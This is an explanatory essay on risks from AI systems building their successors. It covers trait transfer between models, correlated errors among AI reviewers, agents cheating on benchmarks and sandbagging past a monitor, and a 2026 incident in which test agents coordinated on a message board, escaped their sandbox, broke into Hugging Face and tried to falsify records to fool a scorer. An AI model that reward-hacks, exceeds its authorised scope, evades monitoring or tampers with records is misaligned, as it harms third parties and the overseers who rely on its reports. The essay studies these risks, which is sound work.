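Traits did transfer between unrelated models, but the effect was usually tiny. The strongest cases often followed long training that also damaged the student model's language ability. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between different models when the teacher's answers cover a broad range of subjects.

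Tang and colleagues then tried a method closer to one that developers increasingly use. The student writes ordinary text and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The teacher's probabilities cover every word, including "bear", which explains much of this transfer. When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison, the transfer fell sharply, and it almost vanished in one pairing where a small model taught a larger one.

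Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning reliably passes on behaviour. Their student models had learned from number lists that followed a standard opening instruction. When the researchers left out that instruction, the share of answers mentioning wolves dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they retrained the whole network instead of a small add-on (LoRA). Tang's team did find transfer after retraining the whole of a much smaller network, so the question is still open for large models.

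A preference for wolves is harmless, and most of this follow-up work studies preferences for animals because they are easy to measure. But Cloud and colleagues reported that misaligned behaviour could also pass from one model to another through lists of numbers. If that holds for the way developers train large models, they could not keep a predecessor's faults out of its successor just by reading the training data and deleting everything suspicious. The risk would be greatest when both models start from the same base model, as successive versions of one product may do.

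### Many copies with one blind spot

A developer could have thousands of copies of a system review one another's work, but their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a reviewer answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If three independent reviewers agree, the odds that they are right are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, to 1. If the reviewers are copies that always make the same mistakes, the odds are 9 to 1, the same as for one reviewer.

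Real copies fall somewhere in between, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose copies share only half their mistakes, so they all get the same 5% of questions wrong. A majority vote can remove nearly all the other mistakes, but even a thousand copies would still get that 5% wrong, so the odds that the majority is right would be no better than 19 to 1.

*PostTrainBench* describes a repeated error. One benchmark was available online with its test questions in a section labelled "train". OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max often missed this and trained on the questions. Across 12 runs with that benchmark, it made the mistake with three of the four raw models. A second copy checking the work could easily have trusted the same label, though nobody tested that. In *BAITBENCH*, by contrast, the same agent took a shortcut on only some tasks of the same kind, so additional copies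 could have caught some of the cheating.

Using a different company's model as the reviewer should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Prasad and colleagues used one Claude model and one GPT model to judge which runs had cheated, and found no significant sign that either was more lenient towards agents from its own family. A third model, from a family that had not taken part, agreed with each of the two on more than 93% of runs. The researchers also checked the judges against human reviewers, which matters because models that learned from similar text could agree on a wrong answer. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that institutions that rely on the same models could fail together.

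### Could a system shape its successors on purpose?

Cheating agents and hidden traits can damage a successor unintentionally. Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility that misaligned systems could deliberately "poison" the development of their successors, though they give no observed case. To do this, a system would need a reason to influence its successor, a way to do so, access to the training process, and a way to escape notice.

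AI systems already have some access to the process of building other models. They write most of the code at some laboratories, and agents in *PostTrainBench* chose the training data for other models. People still review much of this work, but Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find faults.

There is also some evidence that a system could influence its successor through data. Tang's team trained its teacher models to prefer bears, using AI-written documents that presented bears as the animal people love most. An agent that writes training documents could in principle pass on its own preference in the same way. Subliminal learning might be harder to detect, but it would be unreliable if Nief's team is right about how easily it breaks.

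Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gasteiger and others in which models deliberately did poor work on machine-learning experiments and a basic AI monitor didn't detect it. The study shows that models can do this, but not that they are inclined to. However, Opus 4.6 tried to disguise copied test questions while training another model, and in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions. Opus 4.6 was apparently trying to get a better score, not to give the new model a particular goal.

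Such a motive is still conjectural. A system whose only goal is a high score on its current task has no obvious reason to care about its successor's goals, but a system with goals beyond the task might. It would then face the same problem its developers face now, because nobody knows how to give an AI system a precise goal and be sure that it has worked. If it expected its successor to have different goals, it might prefer to delay the successor instead. Rank and colleagues want to test whether agents will plant hidden behaviour or pursue hidden objectives while training other models.

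### Does drift add up or level off?

Clark argues that errors will pile up over many generations unless an alignment method is "100% accurate". Suppose each new system keeps the intended goals with probability 0.99, and failures are independent and never repaired. The chance that a line of systems still has the intended goals after 50 generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. After 500 generations, it is less than 1%. With a probability of 0.999 per generation, the chance is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

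The total error can level off if developers can correct part of it in each generation. Let "drift" be the distance between a system's goals and the intended ones. Suppose each generation first removes a fifth of the drift it inherits and then adds one unit of its own. Drift rises from 1 to 1.8, then 2.44, and approaches 5, because at that level each generation would remove one unit and add one.

Drift could also compound, for instance if a slightly misaligned system did a worse job of aligning the next one. The table shows all three cases, with one new unit of drift per generation.

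| What happens to inherited drift | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth disappears | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| It stays the same | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| It grows by a tenth | 16 | 1,164 | about 138,000 |

It is reasonable to assume that developers will correct faults they can see. They don't have to build each model only from the previous one. They can also return to human text, compare the new model's behaviour with a written description of what they want, and retrain it where it falls short. Keeping the original data in training limits model collapse in a similar way, by stopping later generations from drifting too far. But levelling off helps only if people can tolerate five units of drift.

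The calculation without repair applies to faults that nobody can detect, or that a system protects. Even then, it may be wrong to assume that the risk in each generation is independent. If every generation uses the same alignment method, the 1% could be the chance that the method has a basic flaw. The method would then work every time or fail every time, and 99% of lines would survive 50 generations.

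The chance of failure could also change from one generation to the next. It would rise if more capable systems became harder to check. Some researchers expect it to fall, because a roughly aligned system would help to correct itself. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made such an argument in 2017. A system that wants to help its developers would want them to find its faults, so it would point them out and take care not to pass them on. Each generation would be better at this than the last. If the chance of failure started at 1% and halved with every generation, about 98% of lines would avoid failure, however many generations there were.

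This argument requires the first system to be good enough, and a system that recognises a fault to also avoid it. The *BAITBENCH* results cast doubt on the second requirement, because awareness of a problem was often not enough to stop agents from cheating. For six of the seven agents, the records showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs in which they cheated. Agents cheated in 56% of runs whether or not they were asked to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. These were narrow tasks with a score to maximise, so agents might behave better when they have to choose what a successor should value.

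Even a system that was sincerely trying to help would miss some faults. If it had a slightly wrong idea of what people want, it would see a successor with the right idea as faulty and "correct" it. If developers remove only the faults they can see, visible drift may therefore level off while hidden drift keeps growing in the same line of systems.

How often new generations arrive also matters, because people need time to correct drift. Suppose they take a year to find and remove a fifth of it. With one generation a year, drift levels off at 5 units. With one a month, people remove only about 1.8% of the inherited drift per generation, and drift levels off at about 54 units if each monthly generation adds as much new drift as a yearly one did. If each adds only a twelfth as much, because it is a smaller change, drift levels off at about 4.5 units.

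## How much harm could a mistake do in the world?

More capable AI could make mistakes less often but make the worst ones larger. Suppose 5,000 doctors each treat 2,000 patients, and each doctor independently has a 5% chance of being wrong about a new drug. About 250 doctors will be wrong, so about 500,000 of the 10 million patients will get bad advice. Now suppose a single AI system advises everyone and has only a 1% chance of being wrong. The average number of patients who get bad advice falls to 100,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 10 million, which is 20 times as many as with the doctors. The system's mistake would also be harder to notice, because there would no longer be 4,750 doctors giving different advice.

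Greater ability also makes new mistakes possible. Only a program that can find security flaws could break into another company's servers by accident. And people will trust a reliable system with more, so a rare failure may come when it is in charge of something important. The average harm is a reasonable guide to how much to worry when people can repair the damage, but one enormous mistake that they can't repair can outweigh all the small ones that the system avoided.

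### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden code by exploiting a particular flaw in a piece of software. It was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and its instructions allowed it to use only that flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended flaw doesn't work in 30% to 40% of the programs, which makes those tasks impossible.

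The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an independent report by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Events ran roughly as follows:

1. In May, during training, agents began leaving one another messages in a shared store of software packages. They also found a way to reach the internet through it.
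2. In late June, agents gained administrator access to the store. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but those on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
3. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Security staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests.
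4. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. One with an impossible task set up a new message board, and more than 50 others found it within hours.
5. On 10 July, an agent found login details for Hugging Face that were exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds of others joined the attack.
6. Over that weekend, they spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems. The attack then faded, but agents went on to take control of part of OpenAI's own research network.
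7. On 19 July, a security alert prompted OpenAI to start stopping the tests. A day later it connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

About 1,200 agents used the July message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden codes without solving their tasks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

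The damage was limited. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. It found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. OpenAI's agents also broke into an application run by a customer of another company, Modal.

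No single action stopped the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, closed the flaws and removed the intruders, but Wijk and colleagues found that activity had already dropped sharply on 12 July. They attribute the drop to many agents, including all the main coordinators, reaching the end of their runs, and to the attack having produced little of use to the agents. OpenAI began shutting down the tests only a week later. It says the system it was using by late August to monitor its models' reasoning would have caught the agents more than a day before the breach. In July it already monitored much of its other work this way, but not these tests.

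### Seven hundred agents with the same wrong idea

The attack did not require superintelligence. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Human hackers have broken into companies in similar ways. The agents' advantage was that they could divide up the work and share every discovery immediately. Some deliberately ruined their own chances at the test to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, however long it ran.

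The agents also tended to fail together. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in. A few refused, and at least one hesitated because its task did not permit harm to real systems. That agent went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Having many agents added little protection, as with copies that review one another's work.

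The incident does not show how often AI systems would attack other companies in normal use, because OpenAI had switched off many safeguards to measure hacking skill. In later tests, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computer systems when they ran with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT. Martin Alderson, cited in Willison (2026), points out that Hugging Face was also unusually exposed because it runs models and code that strangers upload.

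There is also little evidence that the agents wanted to escape human control. Many looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated aim was always to fool the scoring program, not people. However, the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and far too many records to read. They had to leave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

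On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a "major warning shot" that might be the last. It is certainly a warning that systems can do large-scale harm without a grand plan. Whether more warnings will come before something worse depends on how quickly the systems improve and how they fail, and we can't determine either from one incident.

### When the defence has to be manufactured

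Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could lead to far greater harm if dangerous capabilities arrive faster than society can adapt. In their example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each person.

Suppose a new virus has infected 1,000 people, and the number doubles every four days. If nothing slows it, it will infect a billion people in about 80 days. Suppose a vaccine takes 100 days to design, and clinics can then give 40 million doses a day. Vaccinating eight billion people takes another 200 days, so the whole response takes 300. If AI cut the design time to one day, the response would still take 201 days. The faster design would save many lives if other measures had slowed the virus, but it could not stop the first billion infections.

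Defenders are in a better position when both the threat and the remedy are software. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It had to use GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run. Even in computing, defence can be slow because people have to approve a repair and install it on every machine.

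The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. For example, Chan and colleagues describe how AI systems that could help someone make a biological weapon might become available before there are good safeguards against misuse. They also point out that AI may become superhuman in a few areas, such as mathematics or hacking, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to prepare for superhuman AI in other areas.

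### Losing the ability to switch it off

Chan and colleagues also worry that people could lose control of AI systems. They cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of AI acting outside the environment its developers intended. A more capable system might keep running on computers its developers don't control, in a network that is hard to shut down. If it worked against human interests, the worst outcomes could include human extinction.

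The agents in July were a long way from that. They depended on OpenAI's computers and could do nothing more once their runs ended. To survive a shutdown, a system would have to copy itself elsewhere, obtain enough computing power and avoid discovery. It would also need goals that gave it a reason to do all this. The attack is evidence that current systems can get past some barriers, but it is little evidence of whether they could do the rest.

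Extinction would require even more. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and in different circumstances, so a disaster that destroys cities or governments might leave many survivors. Anyone who argues that AI could kill everyone has to explain why efforts to stop it, survive and adapt would all fail.

People could also lose control without any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual process in which institutions hand over more and more decisions until nobody can realistically take them back. If a country let AI run its electricity grid for thirty years while the engineers who knew how to run it retired, the government could still switch off the AI, but only by causing a blackout that it could not end. People can hand over decisions without losing control in this way as long as they keep a workable alternative, but keeping one costs money and may seem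 wasteful while the AI is doing well.

### When AI does exactly what people ask

A perfectly obedient system can still do enormous harm if someone asks for the wrong thing. That person might be a terrorist who wants a weapon or someone trying to help. In 1928 the American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues were looking for a refrigerant that would neither burn nor poison people. They found CFCs, which met both requirements. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. By then, people had used them in refrigerators and spray cans for decades.

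Faster invention would make mistakes like this more serious if the harm still took as long to appear. Suppose people start using one product with a hidden danger every ten years, and each danger takes 46 years to notice, as it did with CFCs. Four or five of these products would be in use before the first warning. If AI made invention ten times as fast, about 46 would be in use by then.

AI might also warn us earlier. Molina and Rowland predicted the danger from known chemistry, 11 years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A capable AI system might have made the same prediction in the 1930s if someone had asked. But the loss over Antarctica was much greater than Molina and Rowland had predicted, because it involved reactions on ice clouds that they had not considered. Better reasoning could catch some harms at the design stage but miss others until somebody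 measured them.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but they would have no way to put it back if they did.

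Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. They require uranium or plutonium, which take a large industrial effort to produce, so only governments have built them. If anyone could make one at home from common materials, and only one person in a million wanted to use it, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and the police could not stop them all.

Bostrom argues that the danger depends on how society works as well as on the technology. At present, governments can't reliably prevent individuals from doing something secretly, the world has no effective way to solve its most serious coordination problems, and a few people would be willing to cause mass destruction. He hypothesises that unless these conditions change, continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He leaves open whether this is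 true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Some technologies that could destroy civilization, which Bostrom calls "black balls", might not look dangerous when people invent them. His example of a hidden risk is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers, who were among the best physicists in the world, expected an explosion of about six megatons, but it reached 15 because a form of lithium they had assumed would do nothing added to the reaction. Their mistake was small compared with what they got right, but fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

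If one new technology in a thousand would by default devastate civilisation, the chance of inventing at least one is about 10% after 100 inventions and 63% after 1,000. Recursive self-improvement would leave much less time between inventions to notice a danger and prepare for it. It would not necessarily change the total risk, since a slower civilisation might eventually invent the same thousand technologies.

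The comparison with an urn makes invention seem more random than it is. People choose what to work on and often have some idea of what they will find. Some inventions also protect against others, so the order in which they arrive can matter more than how many there are. Bostrom has long argued for developing protective technologies first. His paper also considers much stronger policing and world government as ways to survive a black ball. Whoever held such powers could misuse them and might then be impossible to remove.

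### Power that nobody can take back

Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could weaken the checks that governments, companies and states place on one another. Those checks work only if no one can think and act far better than everyone else. Suppose one country is six months ahead in AI. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast and the gap stays at six months, its rivals are five years behind at today's pace. The leader might use this lead to gain a decisive military advantage, for instance in cyberspace, and its rivals might attack early to prevent that.

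AI could also remove a check on rulers in every country. A ruler who wants to stay in power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. Chan and colleagues expect that the ruler would need fewer people to cooperate if AI did much of the state's work.

The result could be lock-in, in which later generations can no longer change a distribution of power or a set of values. Dictatorships have ended because rulers died, supporters changed sides or enemies won. An AI system could in principle keep enforcing a ruler's wishes without aging or changing its goals. Under lock-in, a mistake that people might otherwise have corrected after a generation would continue indefinitely.

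Even a government with good intentions could make that mistake. In 1700 slavery was legal in much of the world, and many respected thinkers saw nothing wrong with it. If a state of that time could have made its laws permanent, it might have done so believing it was protecting civilisation. People today may have moral blind spots of the same kind.

Lock-in would be hard to achieve, though. A ruler would need a large lead over every rival, and AI capabilities spread quickly. According to research that Chan and colleagues cite, publicly downloadable models are only about four months behind the best private ones. The ruler's AI would also have to keep the same goals through many upgrades, even though AI systems can pass flaws on to their successors. If the ruler could not stop those goals from drifting, he or she might lose control to the AI.

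### Why slow adoption might limit the damage

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have much more time than these scenarios suggest. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products, and argue that each happens at its own pace. Where errors can do serious harm, as in medicine, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators have to be satisfied.

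Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence is not the same as power, the ability to change the world. Although people today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age, they are far more powerful because they have better technology. AI adds to that technology, so an AI system that tried to seize control would face people who had powerful AI of their own.

A system would also have to prove reliable before people gave it access to anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a system that took instructions too literally would cause trouble in minor jobs long before a company put it in charge of a major one. Slow adoption gives people time to see such failures while they are small. In a later guide to the essay, they maintained that even when everyone can use an AI tool immediately, people need time to make it a meaningful part of their work, according to daily.dev's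 *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

The Hugging Face attack partly supports them. The agents relied on ordinary security flaws, the company had AI to help it respond, and ordinary fixes closed off their way in. But OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the attack, and Hugging Face had not chosen to adopt it. Slow adoption limits the harm from systems that can do damage only after organisations adopt them. It offers less protection against a system that breaks out of a laboratory, and none against a virus that spreads without anyone's consent.

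The small early failures that Narayanan and Kapoor expect did occur. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board in late May, and further warnings followed in June and early July, but the company kept testing. Slow adoption can give people time to learn from small mistakes, but they also have to recognise the warnings and stop.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, argues that AI may be very different from normal technology and that superintelligent AI could bring tremendous changes. Slow early adoption would not rule this out. If laboratories used their best systems mainly for AI research, those systems might improve rapidly for several years while hospitals and factories changed little. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the systems would still have to go through the same slow process of adoption before they could do much in the world.

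### What 25 researchers were worried about

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release it publicly. The main reason given for keeping it internal was that a release would help competitors. Those who expected a release thought companies would need the revenue.

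Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although in 16 interviews researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth.

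It is harder to tell how common concern about the concentration of power was. Field and colleagues list it in their summary among the most frequent concerns, but their detailed results record it in only six interviews. One former employee of a leading AI company feared that the first organisation to automate AI research would gain permanent control over AI's future.

These numbers don't represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) agreed to take part. They found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions, and others through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already thought the subject important were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. One researcher identified the themes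 in the interviews, and an AI system sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

The two largest groups also tended to disagree. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen rapid progress firsthand, but their employers benefit when investors believe in that progress. Academics had less access to the newest systems, and some said that taking an intelligence explosion seriously could damage their reputations. All of them spoke before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic and almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so their views may have changed.

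## Can mistakes be caught and undone in time?

The damage a mistake does depends partly on how much people build on it before they find it. Suppose AI progress runs at ten times today's pace and a mistake takes six months to find. By then, developers will have built on it an amount of progress that would take five years today. By Chan and colleagues' figures, software efficiency would grow roughly 10,000-fold in those six months, compared with about 2.5-fold at today's pace.

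Faster research should also speed up the search for faults, but perhaps not by as much. Suppose finding a fault now takes three months of analysis and three months of waiting for it to appear in use. If AI makes research, including the analysis, ten times as fast but doesn't shorten the wait, finding the fault takes 3.3 months. In that time, research would make almost three years' worth of progress at today's pace. To find a fault before any more progress is made than today, people would have to find it in about 18 days. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took at least seven weeks after first noticing its agents' message board to stop the tests behind the attack on Hugging Face.

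### Which mistakes can people undo?

| Mistake | What people can do about it | What they can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in a model that only its developer runs | Return to an earlier saved version | The work done since |
| A false proof | Withdraw it and every result that relies on it | The time spent on those results |
| A flawed model that thousands of people have downloaded | Publish a better one and ask people to switch | The copies that people keep |
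| Public instructions for making a weapon | Guard the materials | The secret |
| A new virus that spreads between people | Treat the sick and vaccinate the rest | The dead |
| Lock-in | Nothing, by definition | The chance to choose differently |

A fault can become harder to undo while people are still looking for it. A company can delete a flawed model, but once someone has stolen a copy, deleting the original no longer solves the problem.

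Going back can also lose a company so much progress that it decides against it. At ten times today's pace, a company that returned to its last sound version might lose five years' worth of progress while its competitors kept theirs. It would be tempted to patch the new model instead and hope that the patch fixed everything the fault had affected.

Trying things and repairing what breaks is often the quickest way to learn when people can undo their mistakes. They need some way to rule out irreversible mistakes beforehand.

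### A machine that changes only what it can prove

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, relies on proof to do this. It has a program for solving problems, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its starting code, its surroundings and its goal, such as the total reward it can expect over its lifetime. It works as follows:

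1. The problem solver does its ordinary work while the proof searcher goes through possible proofs.
2. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to some new program now would bring more expected reward than carrying on as before.
3. If it finds one, the machine overwrites itself with the new program, which may include a new proof searcher.

The option of carrying on as before includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. But if the axioms describe the world wrongly, the machine could prove that a disastrous change is beneficial.

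The machine would also reject most of the changes that AI developers make. A programmer can prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same output as the old one, but nobody can prove that training a model on another million documents will make its answers more useful, because "useful" has no exact definition and depends on who is asking. Some good changes may also have no proof, because of Gödel's theorem.

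### Why a system can't simply trust its successor's proofs

Even a system with true axioms has trouble approving a successor that also reasons by proof. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

An AI system might be designed to act only after proving from its axioms that the action is safe. If it were to build a faster successor with the same rule and axioms, it couldn't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor would meet situations nobody has foreseen. It would have to argue in general that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only when it has proved that the action is safe.

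That argument assumes that whatever the axioms prove is true. The assumption seems harmless, since the first system already acts on the same axioms. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if the axioms prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, they also prove S itself. The argument uses Gödel's result that axioms of this kind can prove their own consistency only if they contradict themselves:

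1. Suppose the axioms prove "if S has a proof, then S is true".
2. Add "S is false" as a new axiom. The longer list now proves that S has no proof from the original axioms.
3. If S has no such proof, adding "S is false" can't cause a contradiction. So the longer list proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the longer list must contradict itself.
5. So the original axioms rule out "S is false", which means that they prove S.

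If a system could prove its axioms trustworthy for every statement, including "0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, so its axioms would be worthless.

One partial solution is to give the first system stronger axioms than its successor, including the axiom that the successor's axioms prove only truths. The successor must then give its own successor still weaker axioms. A system that starts with 100 such layers can approve a line of 100 generations, and the last one can't approve another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this weakening, but said they only partly solved the underlying problem.

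A system that trusts its future versions too easily can put off a task forever, a failure that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called the procrastination paradox in 2014. Suppose a system has to press a button at some point. It proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing today. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

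Other researchers replaced proof with degrees of confidence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to treat its own future probabilities as reliable. The method is far too slow for practical use.

Löb's theorem rules out only one kind of certainty about successors, and they may still be trustworthy. People can't prove that their own reasoning is reliable, but they still train students and hire colleagues on the evidence of past work. For today's systems, the lack of an exact definition of "safe" is a more immediate obstacle than the theorem.

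### What a test can rule out

Practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on tests. If a system passes all of 3,000 independent tests, people can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million, they need it to pass about three million tests in a row. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

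Proof can still help with parts of a system that people can describe exactly. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The work took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. If AI greatly reduced that labor, developers could run a model they didn't trust behind verified barriers. That would limit which computers the model could reach, but not what it could persuade people to do.

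### Can AI find the faults faster?

AI could also do much of the work of finding and correcting faults. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, on a problem that resembles people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A weak model, which is often wrong, labels examples, for instance by picking the better of two chatbot replies. A stronger model learns from those labels, and the aim is to make it as good as it would be if they were all correct.

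The score is the share of the gap that a method closes between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model could reach with correct labels. If those are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

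The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight hours a day for seven days. They could also invent new methods, while the researchers had tuned existing ones. But a laboratory can buy another 800 hours of agents' work much more easily than it can hire seven times as many researchers.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. To find the right answer to a question, an agent could submit its predictions twice, changing only that answer, and see which version scored higher. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The better one worked for both mathematics and programming, while the other worked only for mathematics. When they adapted another of the agents' top methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain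 was too small to distinguish from noise.

The task was unusually easy to score. Wen and colleagues had the correct labels, each training run took less than two hours, and a single number measured success. People supervising a system that knows more than they do may have no correct labels for checking whether a method worked.

### Repairing ten known faults

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader task (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, 2026). They chose ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

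The agents' score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve the model's results on every one to score above zero. The best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for flattery and 96% for reward hacking, with the other faults in between. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods could not pass if they clearly damaged the model's general abilities, as measured by three standard tests.

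For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see their scores and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people could choose what to measure, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine the results.

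In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. A self-improvement loop would need weaker systems to correct their stronger successors in this way. The result is encouraging, but 65% may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved in general, because Sonnet 5 was working to raise the model's score on that same audit.

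Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had only resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The monitor ran on Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it could have missed tricks that the agents did not recognise as cheating.

An agent can't improve a score that doesn't exist, so this approach is least useful for a fault that nobody has discovered yet. Some faults may also appear only when a system works for days. In 48 hours, an agent can run dozens of half-hour experiments but only one that lasts two days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety research could speed up less than capabilities research. If the two keep pace today, and AI makes safety research four times as fast and capabilities research ten times as fast, then each year safety research would fall behind by another six years of work at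 today's pace.

### The pauses of 2026

Slowing progress also gives people more time to correct faults. If AI progressed at twice today's pace instead of ten times, a fault that took six months to find would have the equivalent of one year of progress at today's pace built on it, rather than five.

AI companies paused some of their work several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

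On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters later cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

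These decisions delayed the companies' work and may have reduced their revenue, so they are some evidence that developers will stop when they see a clear problem. But each company acted after an incident and decided for itself when to resume. A two-week pause may be long enough to install better monitoring, but it gives people little extra time to find a fault that takes six months to appear.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

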